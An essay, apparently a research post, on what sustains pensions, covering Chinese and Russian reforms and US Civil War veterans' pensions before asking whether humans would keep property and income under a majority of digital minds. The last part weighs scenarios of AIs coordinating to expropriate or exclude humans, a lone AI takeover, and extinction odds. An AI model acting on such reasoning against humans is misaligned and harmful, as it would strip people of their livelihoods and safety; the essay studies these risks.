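Before the 1990s, Chinese pensions went mainly to people who worked for the state, including employees of state-owned companies. Many of these companies were losing money, and between 1998 and 2003 they laid off almost 30 million workers. The government had promised these workers lifelong security. They often lived near their coworkers, so they could organize protests more easily than most people.

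The government responded by building a pension system for urban workers in general. It counted the laid-off workers' years in state companies as though they had paid contributions. Private companies and their employees helped fund these pensions through a pay-as-you-go scheme.

*Contentious Origins of Authoritarian Social Protection* (2024) tests whether fear of unrest drove this. Counties with more laid-off workers collected more social insurance money from private companies. Those counties might have differed in other ways, so the study also uses the locations of factories that Mao Zedong's government scattered across the country between 1964 and 1972 to protect them from a nuclear war. The government often put these factories in places that made little economic sense, and many later failed. Counties with more of these factories had more layoffs, which led to higher collections. The study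 also finds that layoffs increased protests, which increased redistribution.

Private employees who paid into the scheme then had a reason to support it, because they were owed future pensions. The government needed still more contributors to pay those pensions. Enrollment rose from 85 million workers in 1998 to 349 million in 2021. A government that starts by buying off one group can thus end up owing pensions to many others.

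Chinese retirees have continued to protest when they lose benefits. In early 2023 crowds gathered in Wuhan, Dalian and other cities after local governments cut the money they put into personal medical accounts. For some retirees in Wuhan, many of them former steelworkers, the monthly payment fell from about 260 yuan to 83. Police detained some protesters, and the cut remained. But the central government told local insurers to cover medicines from more pharmacies, which met part of the complaint. These protests concerned health benefits, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen if the government cut pensions.

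The government was more cautious when it raised the retirement age. Over 15 years starting in January 2025, the age is rising from 60 to 63 for men, from 55 to 58 for women in professional and managerial jobs, and from 50 to 55 for other women. The first men affected had to wait only one extra month. From 2030 the minimum contribution period will also rise gradually, from 15 years to 20. People who had already retired lost nothing. The change caused anger online but no large street protests, although censorship makes it hard to tell how unpopular it was.

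### What a higher pension age cost Vladimir Putin

Russia's government moved faster. On June 14, 2018, the day the country opened the football World Cup, it proposed raising the pension age from 60 to 65 for men and from 55 to 63 for women. Men's life expectancy at birth was under 68, and many feared they would not live long enough to collect much.

About nine in ten Russians opposed the plan. The independent Levada Center found that President Vladimir Putin's approval rating fell from 79 percent in May to 65 percent in June. People may hesitate to criticize an autocrat to a pollster, so the level is unreliable, but such a sudden fall is hard to dismiss. Tens of thousands of people joined protests over the summer, and police detained about a thousand at demonstrations on one day in September. Russian elections weren't free, but voters could still use some of them to embarrass the government,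 and candidates backed by the Kremlin lost the governorships of three regions that autumn.

In August Putin went on television to soften the plan. The new age for women would be 60 instead of 63, and mothers of three or more children could retire earlier. People due to retire in the first two years could claim their pensions six months before the new schedule allowed. But men still had to wait until 65. Parliament passed the law within weeks.

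The government had tried to protect itself from the start by promising existing retirees pension increases above inflation and leaving alone the separate pensions that soldiers and police can draw after 20 years of service. It had reason to be careful with retirees, who had blocked roads in 2005 after it replaced benefits such as free bus travel with cash. It had responded to those protests with more money.

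Even so, Putin got most of what he wanted. He kept power, and the higher pension ages remain, although his approval stayed mostly in the sixties until early 2022, well below its level before the announcement. In France, a smaller increase lasted less than three years before parliament suspended it. Public anger can make an autocrat soften a cut, but reversing the cut later is much harder without a real opposition in parliament.

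### Old people with little power

China's pension for the rural old is hard to explain by fear or loyalty. Most of the rural old live far from the centers of government, few can strike or organize a large protest, and they don't run ministries or command troops. The government created the pension in 2009. According to Kemmerling and Neugart (2019), in *Redistributive pensions in the developing world*, it covered more than 89 million additional people within three years and raised rural coverage from 30 to 55 percent.

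The Chinese government may pay pensions to the rural old because their children matter more to it than they do. Hundreds of millions of people have left the countryside to work in cities and factories, and a parent's pension can reduce what they have to send home. The original rules explicitly linked parents' pensions to their children. People already over 60 could draw the basic pension without having contributed, but their adult children were expected to join the scheme and pay in.

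Kemmerling and Neugart offer a broader explanation. In their model, even a government that doesn't need to win elections weighs the support of four groups: the young and the old in cities, and the young and the old in the countryside. The government has more reason to introduce a pension as people move to cities and urban wages rise relative to rural ones, or as the duty to support one's parents weakens.

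In the model, the duty to support one's parents partly substitutes for pensions. Kemmerling and Neugart found that pension coverage and spending tended to be lower in developing countries where more people considered making their parents proud a major goal in life. Poverty may explain some of this. But a ruler who sincerely believes that the old deserve care may expect their children to provide it, and Chinese law requires adult children to support their parents.

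Shared norms could still help explain why the rural old get any pension. Chinese advocates of higher rural pensions argue that farmers earned them by paying agricultural taxes and delivering cheap grain to the state for decades. The rural pension also costs only about a thirteenth as much as the employees' scheme, so even a weak sense of obligation might sustain it.

It has not been enough to make the pension generous. The national minimum rose from 55 yuan a month in 2009 to 123 yuan in 2024, though many local governments pay more. Relative to average rural income, the minimum was worth about half as much in 2024 as in 2009. The government has never taken the pension away, but it has let rural retirees fall further behind while paying officials and urban workers far more.

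Brazil has run a rural pension under both a dictatorship and a democracy. The military government created it in 1971 and paid half the minimum wage from the age of 65, normally to only one person per household. After the return to democracy, the constitution of 1988 promised a full minimum wage to men from 60 and women from 55, including wives who had got nothing before. Elections probably helped bring about this change, but they may not fully explain it, since rural unions also pressed for it while the constitution was being written.

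## What kept the pensions of American Civil War veterans in place?

The United States paid pensions to Union (Northern) veterans of the Civil War of 1861–1865 and their dependents until 2020. Nobody who grew up after the war could become a Union veteran, so millions of later taxpayers paid for a pension they could never earn through service, though some could still qualify by marrying a veteran. Close elections and a budget surplus best explain why these pensions became so generous, but they explain less well why Congress was still raising them after most of the veterans had died.

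### From war wounds to old age

In 1862 Congress began paying pensions to soldiers disabled in the war and to the widows and orphans of those who died. An enlisted man who could no longer do heavy manual work got $8 a month, about 30 percent of an unskilled laborer's earnings, according to Costa (1998), in *Union Army Pensions and Civil War Records*. Officials later set rates for lesser injuries, such as $6 for losing a big toe and $12 for losing the sight of one eye. Over the next fifty years, the program became an old-age pension for veterans.

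| Year | Change | Monthly pension for a veteran |
|---|---|---|
| 1862 | Pensions for men disabled by their service | Up to $8 for enlisted men |
| 1879 | Back pay to the date of the disability | Unchanged |
| 1890 | Pensions for men unable to do manual labor, whatever the cause, except "vicious habits" | $6 to $12 |
| 1904 | President Theodore Roosevelt orders officials to treat age as a disability from 62 | $6 to $12 |
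| 1907 | Congress puts pensions by age into law | $12 from 62, $15 from 70, $20 from 75 |
| 1912 | Pensions rise with both age and length of service | $13 to $30 |

The Arrears Act of 1879 gave veterans a strong reason to apply for pensions. Until then, someone who applied years after the war generally got a pension only from the date of application. Under the act, the government also paid everything it would have owed since the injury. At $8 a month, fifteen years of back pay came to $1,440, nearly four years' wages for an unskilled laborer. The yearly cost of the system more than doubled in two years.

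Under the Dependent Pension Act of 1890, veterans no longer had to link a disability to the war. They needed only ninety days' service and an honorable discharge, and could claim regardless of wealth. Officials gave the minimum pension to men of 65 unless they showed "unusual vigor", so the law worked partly as an old-age pension even before Roosevelt's order. The number of pensioners almost doubled between 1889 and 1892.

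Costa counts just over 100,000 pension recipients in 1866 and almost a million at the peak in 1902. Pensions and other veterans' benefits peaked as a share of the federal budget in 1893, at 43 percent according to Rockoff's *The Changing Role of America's Veterans* (2001). Wilson (2010) puts the peak at 41.6 percent. But the federal government was so small that this was only about 1 percent of national output, far less than rich countries spend on pensions today.

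### Votes and a full treasury

After the war, Republicans and Democrats were closely matched in much of the East and Midwest. Skocpol (1996), in *The Politics of American Social Policy, Past and Future*, writes that veterans and the people tied to them could decide elections there. Republicans could also manage pension applications to benefit competitive states just before important elections. Holcombe (1999), in *Veterans Interests and the Transition to Government Growth*, writes that veterans supported the Republicans in exchange for larger pensions. But Democrats wanted these votes too, and the Arrears Act passed by overwhelming majorities with support from both parties.

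The Grand Army of the Republic, a veterans' organization founded in 1866, had more than 400,000 members by 1890. UNC Press, which published a history of the organization, calls it the most powerful single-issue lobby of the late nineteenth century. But it probably did little to get the Arrears Act passed, because it had shrunk during the depression of the 1870s. Claim agents, who charged veterans for help with pension applications, campaigned hard for that law. One of them, George Lemon, founded a newspaper for veterans in 1877 and used it to demand back pay and advertise for clients. The Grand Army became important from the mid-1880s, when its local clubs kept northern congressmen interested in pensions.

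The lobbyists were also lucky that the federal government had run budget surpluses for years before 1890. Rockoff explains that Congress could have reduced the surplus by cutting the tariff, a tax on imports, but this would have angered the businesses the tariff protected from foreign competition. Cutting the taxes on alcohol and tobacco would have angered people who campaigned against drinking and smoking. Spending the surplus on veterans pleased a large group of voters and let Congress keep the tariff high.

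Kang and Rockoff (2007), in *After Johnny Came Marching Home*, looked for the same pattern in earlier wars. They calculated what a private's pensions would have been worth at the end of each war, in 1860 dollars, if he lived another 70 years. The values were $64 for the Revolution, $27 for the War of 1812 and $143 for the Mexican War. The standard rate was always $8 a month, so the values differed mainly because some veterans waited longer. Veterans of 1812 waited 56 years for a pension based on service alone, and they had the bad luck to press their case when the budget was in deficit. Their war had also achieved little, which may have made the public less generous. With so few wars to compare, it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

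Congress kept the 1890 pension law in force even after the financial panic of 1893, when the budget went into deficit. The earlier surplus can therefore explain why Congress raised pensions, but not why it didn't cut them later. In 1820, by contrast, worries about the budget led Congress to strike many veterans of the Revolution from the rolls, though it restored many of them three years later. Common soldiers of the Revolution had no organization like the Grand Army to defend their pensions.

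Close elections don't fully explain the later increases either. Skocpol notes that competition between the two parties weakened in most of the country around 1900, yet Congress raised pensions in 1907 and 1912.

### How much was gratitude?

Supporters of the pensions argued that Union soldiers had "saved the Nation" and should not have to live on charity or poor relief. Politicians had good reason to say this whether or not they believed it, so the pension rates are better evidence of their motives than the speeches. In 1900, according to Costa, a veteran blinded in the war could get up to $100 a month. A veteran blinded in an industrial accident got at most $12. Both men had the same disability and one vote, so Congress would have had little reason to treat them so differently if it had cared only about votes or need. However, few men had been blinded in the war, so it was cheap to be generous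 to them.

Gratitude explains the timing less well. Spending on Union veterans peaked relative to the economy almost thirty years after the war, although we might expect people to feel most grateful just after the fighting ends. Spending on veterans of the Second World War did peak soon after that war. Spending on Union veterans may have peaked later partly because the public felt more sympathy for them as they aged. In 1887 President Grover Cleveland vetoed a more generous pension bill, arguing that they were still too young.

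Union veterans could also cite precedent, because Congress had eventually paid service pensions to veterans of every major earlier war. Rockoff thinks historians often overlook how much this strengthened the veterans' case.

### Why attacks on fraud didn't bring cuts

John Bentley, who took over the Pension Bureau in 1876, believed the government was paying several million dollars a year to people with no right to it. Claimants chose their own witnesses, and local doctors, who needed to stay popular with their patients, judged how disabled the claimants were. Bentley demanded better proof, and the approval rate for first-time claims fell from 67 percent to 47 percent in four years. He also wanted salaried surgeons and clerks to travel the country and question claimants in public.

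Congress never adopted Bentley's plan. Veterans complained that he kept honest men waiting for years, and claim agents resented his scrutiny of their fees. In the 1880 election, Democrats used these complaints against the Republicans. James Garfield, the Republican who won, respected Bentley's work but asked for his resignation the following June.

Critics kept attacking the system. Emerging America's *United States Pension Bureau* describes an 1898 cartoon of a bloated veteran sitting beside a skeletal Uncle Sam. But removing every fraudulent claim would probably have saved little. In a passage quoted in the Social Security Administration's *Civil War Pensions*, Skocpol guesses that the 1910 rolls of almost a million pensioners included several thousand fraudulent ones, and at most some tens of thousands. Even if there were 50,000, removing them all would have left about 95 percent of the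 pensions in place.

Skocpol suspects that overpayment of real veterans was more common than outright fraud. Critics accused pension lawyers of winning undeserved awards, but Costa found no evidence in the files that a veteran's choice of lawyer affected the doctors' ratings or the size of the pension.

Congress could have saved a large amount only by taking money from genuine veterans, and even the veterans' political opponents didn't do this. President Grover Cleveland attacked fraud and waste in the pension system, according to Bunk, which compares his efforts with President Donald Trump's cuts. But Cleveland's Democrats, whose strongest base was in the South, left the 1890 pension law in place when they held the presidency and both houses of Congress from 1893 to 1895.

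The critics had more influence over later veterans' benefits than over existing pensions. Rockoff reports that the Civil War system's reputation for abuse was one reason Congress at first offered soldiers of the First World War insurance and medical care rather than similar pensions. As in many modern pension reforms, existing recipients kept their benefits and the new rules applied only to newcomers.

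### Veterans of the losing side

The federal government paid nothing to men who had served only in the Confederate army. They depended on the Southern states, most of which introduced pensions in the 1880s and 1890s. These pensions usually went only to people with little income or property. Around 1901 they ranged from $15 a year in Georgia to as much as $300 in Tennessee. Rockoff cites an estimate that the states spent $350 million to $400 million in total, which was roughly a tenth as much per veteran as the federal government spent on the Union side.

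The Southern states were poor and had no tariff revenue, so even the small Confederate pensions were a burden. At their peak, they typically took 10 to 20 percent of a state's budget. States devoted more of their spending to these pensions after Republicans or third parties had done well in a race for governor, which suggests that the ruling Democrats used pensions to win back poor white voters.

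Confederate veterans were excluded from the federal pensions, although they too were growing old and had votes, families and, from 1889, a national organization. Their exclusion is consistent with both gratitude and party politics as explanations for the pensions, because they had not served the Union and were of little use to the Republicans who expanded the program. The one exception came in 1958, when Congress, according to Rockoff, pardoned the last surviving Confederate veteran and gave him a pension.

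### After the veterans' votes dwindled

The number of Union veterans fell from 1.83 million in 1865 to 821,000 in 1905. This reduced their voting power but also made generous pensions cheaper. Paying every veteran alive in 1905 twice the 1865 pension would have cost less than paying the 1865 pension to all 1.83 million.

Rockoff finds that the dollar amount spent on the pensions peaked in 1921, 56 years after the war. Inflation during the First World War accounts for part of this, and so do the higher rates that Congress had granted. Reason (1996), in a review of Skocpol's history of the pensions, dates the decline of the pension budget to the late 1890s, when recipients began to die off. That is true of the budget's share of federal spending, which had fallen to 25 percent by 1914.

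The 1912 increase is the best evidence that Congress didn't keep paying the pensions only because their cost was low. By 1910 veterans made up barely 0.6 percent of the population, according to The National Interest's *These Americans Were Receiving Pensions Long Before Social Security*. Their share of the electorate was larger, since children and most women couldn't vote, but still small. Veterans' benefits took up about a quarter of the federal budget. If Congress had cared only about votes and money, it could have frozen the pensions and let inflation and deaths reduce the bill, but it raised them, probably because many voters still felt an obligation to the old soldiers or had one in the family.

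Congress also eased the rules for widows long before most American women could vote. Eventually a young woman could marry an elderly veteran and draw a widow's pension for the rest of her life, and some widows were still collecting in 1999. The widows' male relatives could vote, but election results don't show whether these men helped to protect the pensions.

The Grand Army dissolved in 1956, when its last member died. The last pension recipient was Irene Triplett, born in 1930 to a veteran in his eighties. Her father, Mose, had deserted from the Confederate army in 1863 and joined the Union side, according to The Week's *Irene Triplett, the last American to receive a monthly Civil War pension*. The Spokesman-Review's *Last American to collect Civil War pension* reports that she qualified as the disabled child of a veteran and received $73.13 a month until her death in 2020.

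The government had almost nothing to gain by stopping Triplett's pension of $877.56 a year, and Congress would have had to change the law to do it. The last decades of payment are therefore weak evidence of a strong sense of obligation. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which paid her pension, also served millions of veterans of later wars, who might have objected to a broken promise even though it cost them nothing.

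### How closed was the group?

Union veterans were a closed group with unusually close ties to the people who paid their pensions. Costa reports that 41 percent of northern white men born between 1822 and 1845 served in the Union army, including 81 percent of those born in 1843. In 1890, northern taxpayers too young to have fought were often paying for a father or an uncle. The veterans were also fellow citizens who could vote, and most northerners agreed they had done something of great value. A closed group without these advantages might have lost its pensions much sooner.

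The case still counts against the idea that workers pay only because they expect the same pension themselves. A voter born in 1880 could not expect a Union veteran's pension, and everyone knew that the last veteran would eventually die. If voters had supported the pensions only to secure their own, they should have stopped paying long before he did.

Some voters may have supported the pensions because they wanted the country to be able to recruit soldiers for future wars. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Civil War Pensions* describes how the government raised pensions during the war to attract recruits. If the country had later abandoned its old soldiers, it might have had trouble finding new ones. Young men who might have to fight in the next war, and so become veterans themselves, also had a reason to want the promises of the last one kept.

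White Southerners came closest to being complete outsiders. Most had no relative in the Union army, many had fought against it, and they paid more for imported goods because of the tariff that funded their former enemies' pensions. But they were a minority of the nation's voters, so the fact that they paid doesn't show that a majority of outsiders would choose to keep paying a closed group.

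## Which supports would be missing for humans among a digital majority?

If digital minds (persons or agents that run on computers) came to outnumber humans and do nearly all the work, humans would live much as retirees do now, on what others produce. But the workers supporting them, whether AIs or emulations (working copies of particular human brains), could never become biological humans.

Most of today's supports for pensions would be weaker among a digital majority, and workers would no longer expect to draw the same pension later. Several writers argue that humans could still be safe, but they mostly offer reasons for digital minds to leave human property alone, which is easier than paying humans an income every year.

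### Keeping property and receiving payments

Suppose two humans, Ana and Ben, each need $40,000 a year. Ana owns shares and land worth $1 million, which bring in 4 percent a year. Ben owns nothing and relies on a government payment. Digital minds can keep Ana comfortable just by not taking her assets, but they have to tax themselves every year to do the same for Ben. Ana is like a retiree with a funded pension, and Ben is like one with a pay-as-you-go pension.

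The economist Robin Hanson described an economy run by emulations in his book *The Age of Em*. In a debate about the book on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan compared humans in that economy to General Motors' majority shareholders, who don't need pity for not assembling the cars themselves. The comparison works for Ana but not for Ben, who has no shares. Humans born later would own only what they inherited or what the law gave them.

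### Why don't workers rob retirees?

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson points out that everyone else could in principle agree to kill or enslave retirees and stop supporting "useless parasites". He thinks they don't because such a plan is hard to coordinate, so it would be worthwhile only if the victims owned enough. The first seizure would also make the next one easier to organize, and everyone else would have to worry about being next.

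Retirees are also hard to attack because they live among everyone else. They would hear early of any plan to attack them and could retaliate, suggest other victims or resist. Many people would also lose friends and business partners. Hanson expects the same obstacles to protect humans if robots gain power gradually, stay integrated into society, and use the same law among themselves as with humans. In a 1994 essay, he advised against keeping emulations in separate places or treating them as property, since violence is more common between groups that live apart.

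This helps explain why nobody seizes retirees' houses, but it explains much less about why workers keep paying their pensions. A parliament can cut pensions by passing an ordinary law, without anyone having to organize a conspiracy. Governments have cut future pensions many times since the 1980s without making most people doubt that they would keep their homes and savings.

Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, uses Alaska to argue that the fear of being robbed next protects property. Property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war. Assadi argues that they refrain mainly because Americans everywhere would then doubt that their own property was safe, and would work and invest less. If AIs could own property and earn wages, they would have the same reason not to rob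 humans.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 interview with Filan, Assadi cites Russia as evidence. Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of the country's land and factories. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from people who were producing food and goods. Seizing the shares of humans who do no work might not reduce output.

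*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) bases its case on trade instead. In its model, humans and AIs each decide whether to attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Enforceable contracts change this by letting them make small trades worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

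The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends on how patient the two sides are. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if the two sides valued later gains less than earlier ones, they would generally just need more trades. But more trades are enough only if the value of each trade falls by less than 0.06 percent from the one before. If it falls by 0.1 percent, all future trades together are worth 3,000, and attacking is again the better choice.

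Humans also need something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails without it. Humans could sell land and minerals, but only once. They might be able to sell their labor for much longer, even if AIs became better at every job. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying a slower accountant $300, because she can bill $500 in that half hour.

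Whether AIs would hire humans for the same reason depends on which resource is scarce. If computer chips were scarce, AIs could gain by leaving some jobs to humans, who don't need chips to live. If energy were scarce, humans would compete with AIs for it, and AIs would do better to take all of it and let humans starve.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion for a single AI so powerful that humans can neither punish nor escape it. If the AI is patient, it takes only part of what humans produce, because taking everything would leave it less to take later. Its restraint also depends on humans producing something it wants. Retirees today have little to sell, yet workers still pay their pensions, so trade can't be the main reason pensions have lasted.

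### Votes

A tiny minority can still win a transfer, as Union veterans did when they were well under 1 percent of Americans. Small groups are also cheap to support. A reader commenting on Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines a world with 100 trillion AIs and 10 billion humans, or 10,000 AIs per human. Paying every human $40,000 a year would then cost each AI $4 a year.

Even so, humans might not win much in an election. In Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt's model, when nobody has savings and parties care equally about every voter, a retiree's income equals a worker's income after contributions. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan reports agreeing with Hanson that intelligent machines would earn only enough to subsist. For an AI, that might be very little. If it were $400 a year, the model would give each human about $400. For each human to get $40,000, parties would have to care about a human voter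 roughly a hundred times as much as about an AI.

Votes help only if elections are competitive and humans can take part. Digital minds might copy themselves, so a faction could create billions of voters before an election. One reader imagines AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. They would subsidize oxygen for everyone already alive who needs it, while people born later would have to buy it at market prices. This harsh form of grandfathering would protect every living human but could make having children unaffordable.

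Humans could try to keep the vote for themselves or give themselves a veto over certain laws. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but they note that immigrants without citizenship and foreign companies often keep their property and contracts without having a vote. Even if only humans voted, they would still depend on digital minds to collect taxes and enforce the law. A constitution that nearly everyone with practical power opposed might not last long.

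### Payers who never retire

In the earlier voting example, voters reject pensions by two to one if the workers who pay for them will never draw one, and nobody can keep those workers paying by threatening to withhold their pensions. Digital minds would be in the same position. A digital mind that never aged or stopped working would lose more than a young human worker. At the example's interest rate of 2 percent, the young worker's taxes have a present value of 1.67, while a tax of 1 every 20 years forever has a present value of 3.06.

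Some optimists reply that AIs will become obsolete too. Assadi imagines three kinds of AI, the weakest only a little more capable than humans. The weakest AIs can see that better ones will eventually replace them. If they help establish that the strong may rob anyone who is no longer useful, they may be the next victims. Assadi also suggests that some AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but doesn't rely on this.

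A selfish AI would support payments to humans for this reason only if it thought it would probably need such payments itself. In the example, a middle-aged worker gains only if the chance of receiving the pension is above about 74 percent. For an AI to receive one, it must become obsolete, the scheme must survive until then, and the rules must cover obsolete AIs as well as humans. If each condition has a 90 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the overall chance is 73 percent, slightly below the threshold.

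With 10,000 payers per recipient, the tax would be so small that even a tiny chance of needing help would justify it. But once obsolete AIs qualify, there may be many more recipients. If the same number of new AIs start work every year, and each works for one year and then draws support for 20, there would eventually be 20 recipients per worker. By the budget rule, paying each recipient even 5 percent of the average wage would take workers' entire wages. Rapid growth in the number of working AIs would make the scheme cheaper, but new pay-as-you-go pension schemes also looked cheap until growth slowed.

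An AI could instead prepare for obsolescence by saving. The AIs in Assadi's argument worry about losing property they already own. This gives them a reason to protect Ana's savings along with their own, but no reason to pay Ben.

### Could digital minds exclude only humans?

Filan doubts that AIs would need to protect even Ana. Property rights are useful because they encourage owners to work and invest. A restaurant owner has little reason to clean the floors if the government might take the restaurant away tomorrow. A human who does no work has no work to withhold, so digital minds could protect everyone who does something useful and no one else.

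Assadi replies that no AI should want this rule if it expects to become useless one day. But digital minds could protect all AIs, working or obsolete, and exclude only humans. Hanson's *Retiring Humans* compares humanity's future to retirement, and one reader objects that the difference between humans and robots would make it unusually easy for robots to coordinate against us.

Assadi thinks a war of extermination is unlikely. Most differences between groups don't lead to war, and future conflicts might be between alliances that each include both humans and AIs. Giving AIs rights would also remove one reason for them to unite against humans. But differences between groups can matter even without violence. The United States ended Medicare coverage for some refugees who had paid into it, without changing citizens' coverage. Exclusions like this don't threaten the people who make them, because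 those people will never be in the excluded group.

AIs might also avoid obsolescence. Filan suggests that engineers could design them to be easy to upgrade, which evolution did not do for human brains. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Upgrades might keep some humans employed, but they would do little for those who couldn't or wouldn't change. If an AI thought upgrades gave it a 50 percent chance of staying useful indefinitely, its chance of ever needing support would be at most 50 percent, well below the 74 percent in the example.

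Weaker AIs might still restrain stronger ones. Suppose the best AIs do 60 percent of the work and never expect to become obsolete, while weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi argues that if the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan replies that the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could wreck those computers first, and that small, cheap AIs may always be best for simple jobs. Either way, weaker AIs would have less reason to strike over a cut in Ben's payment than over robbery, because the cut takes away nothing he owns.

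The fear of setting a bad precedent doesn't seem to influence people much today. Filan points out that many people eat pigs without worrying that they are teaching AIs to mistreat weaker beings. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about this, and that animals don't follow a rule against killing either. Pigs have also never owned property or made contracts with us, so the comparison with humans is loose. Still, Filan believes that most people who do worry about dangerous AI are not vegetarians.

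Assadi is wary of relying too heavily on the comparison with retirees because there are "some very human-specific norms about old people". Assadi's case for property doesn't depend on those norms. Hunter-gatherers typically expect good hunters to share their kills and may ostracize or even murder those who refuse, so secure property probably isn't an innate human value, but societies can maintain it because it is useful. Norms about the old are an important part of the case for pensions, though, so this difference between humans and AIs is a bigger problem for Ben than for Ana.

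Even the case for property requires many AIs that depend on one another. A single AI that could do everything it needed would have nobody to fear and no reason to reassure anyone. Assadi gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI will improve itself suddenly enough to produce such an AI. Assadi also puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

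### Family ties and copied humans

Adult children gain from pensions because they might otherwise have to support their parents. An AI has no elderly parents, so it would lack this reason to favor pensions. Emulations might be different, since a digital copy of a person would presumably remember the same parents, spouse and children as the original.

But these ties might reach only a small share of humans. As Caplan describes Hanson's scenario, most emulations descend from a small number of exceptional people. Suppose one engineer has 100 billion copies who all want the original to be comfortable. Giving the original $40,000 a year would cost each copy far less than a cent, while supporting all 10 billion humans through taxes would cost each copy $4. Similarly, in Bohn's voting model, families with many workers per retiree do better by supporting their own relatives privately. The engineer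 and the engineer's friends might live very well while humans who were never copied got nothing.

Affection could also fade. In Hanson's scenario, emulations think so fast that they experience millennia in one human year. A copy that has lived for a thousand years might feel little for the child it remembers, who is only a few months older.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes contracts as a substitute for natural loyalty. Older generations would save for their later years and use bequests to pay younger generations to preserve "old loyalties", much as a parent today can leave more money to the child who visits. This could work for Ana, who can promise part of her fortune to digital minds that look after her interests, but not for Ben, who has nothing to leave.

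Humans might instead ask AIs to repay what their training cost, much as Becker and Murphy treat pensions as repayment for schooling. Assadi expects companies to train AIs that willingly hand over part of their wages, and also suggests giving the company a share of each AI's income. Either arrangement would pay the company's owners. Ben would benefit only if the government held a share on everyone's behalf or taxed the owners.

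### Contributions and need

Humans alive when digital minds become the majority could argue that they earned the support they receive. They built the first digital minds, wrote much of the text that AIs learned from, and may have paid taxes for decades. Digital minds might find this persuasive, as many northerners did when Union veterans cited their service. But the veterans were a closed group that eventually died out, whereas humans will go on having children, and a child born a century later would have made none of these contributions. To support that child on the same grounds, digital minds would have to accept that people can inherit a claim their ancestors earned.

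Some criteria that make pensioners seem deserving would still favor humans. Nobody chooses to be biological, and humans couldn't easily make themselves employable. Identity would count against them, because digital minds could never expect to become human. Need might count against them too. If digital minds earned just enough to keep running, Ben's $40,000 would look like a luxury paid for by the poor. The British public still supports pensioners despite their high living standards, but British workers can expect to become pensioners themselves.

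Digital minds might not judge people by these criteria. Emulations would probably start with human ideas of fairness, and AIs may learn them from human writing, but it is much less certain that either would apply those ideas to humans the way humans apply them to their own old people.

### Laws and contracts

Courts have protected pensions by requiring governments to justify cuts better, give more notice or spread the losses more fairly, but a large enough majority can change even a constitution. If digital minds could vote and were numerous enough, they could meet a two-thirds or three-fifths requirement without any human votes. Humans would therefore need laws that digital minds had their own reasons to keep.

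Hanson proposes enforcing retirement and bequest contracts so consistently that nobody dares to break them. If digital minds rely on the same contract law for their own business, they may fear that breaking contracts with humans would weaken all the others. This protects agreements that humans have already paid for, but not ordinary government payments, which a parliament can usually reduce without breaking any contract.

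Humans could try to turn the payment into property while they still have the power. A government might create an investment fund and give every person a share that nobody could sell or take away. At a return of 4 percent, paying 10 billion people $40,000 each a year would require a fund of $10 quadrillion. That is far more than all the wealth in the world today, though an economy run by digital minds might be much larger. The fund would also need a way to include children born later.

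Even then, a government can shrink a fortune without confiscating it. The reader who imagined a vote on oxygen also suggested that hyperinflation could wipe out humans' inherited wealth. A government could also raise taxes on land until most humans had to sell. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreigners and foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. Humans who had nothing left to trade would lose this protection.

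Stronger groups have sometimes respected weaker groups' property and sometimes seized it. Assadi notes that some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule. But President Andrew Jackson's government drove the Cherokees from their land even though they had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming. Assadi argues that this was irrational because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises. A stronger group may therefore betray a weaker one even when doing so harms its own interests.

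The speed of emulations makes any such guarantee harder to keep. Caplan objects that if each generation of emulations had just a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humans, the chance would reach about 40 percent in a single human year. That implies around 100 generations a year. At that rate, humans would have less than a 1 percent chance of keeping their property for ten years. For a 90 percent chance of keeping it through an 80-year lifetime, the risk per generation would have to be about one in 76,000.

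Hanson replied that he had offered only a "reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan's calculation also assumes the risk stays constant. If each generation that respects human property makes the next more likely to do so, the danger could fall quickly. But one successful seizure might ruin humans, no matter how many earlier generations had respected their property.

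### Unrest

Governments without free elections often pay people whose anger they fear. Chinese workers laid off from state companies won pensions partly because they could organize protests. Humans who did no work couldn't strike, and a government that didn't depend on their cooperation might not fear their marches.

Humans might still be able to cause damage. Assadi points out that weak groups have often used insurgency and terrorism to make conflict damaging for stronger ones. Filan adds that the more valuable property AIs own, the more humans could destroy, unless AIs are also much better at protecting it. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources AIs value if AIs took over.

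Such threats might discourage an attack on humans, but they would be a dangerous way to secure a yearly payment. Attacking a power station every time the government raised Ben's income by less than inflation would be impractical, and frequent attacks would give AIs a reason to see humans as enemies. Assadi is "not at all optimistic" about humans' future in a world where they carry out a lot of terrorism against AIs.

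Digital minds might decide that paying humans costs less than guarding everything against them. China's rural pension costs so little that the government doesn't need a strong reason to keep it. A small payment to humans could be just as easy to keep, but a government that pays only to avoid trouble has little reason to be generous.

### Minds that care about humans

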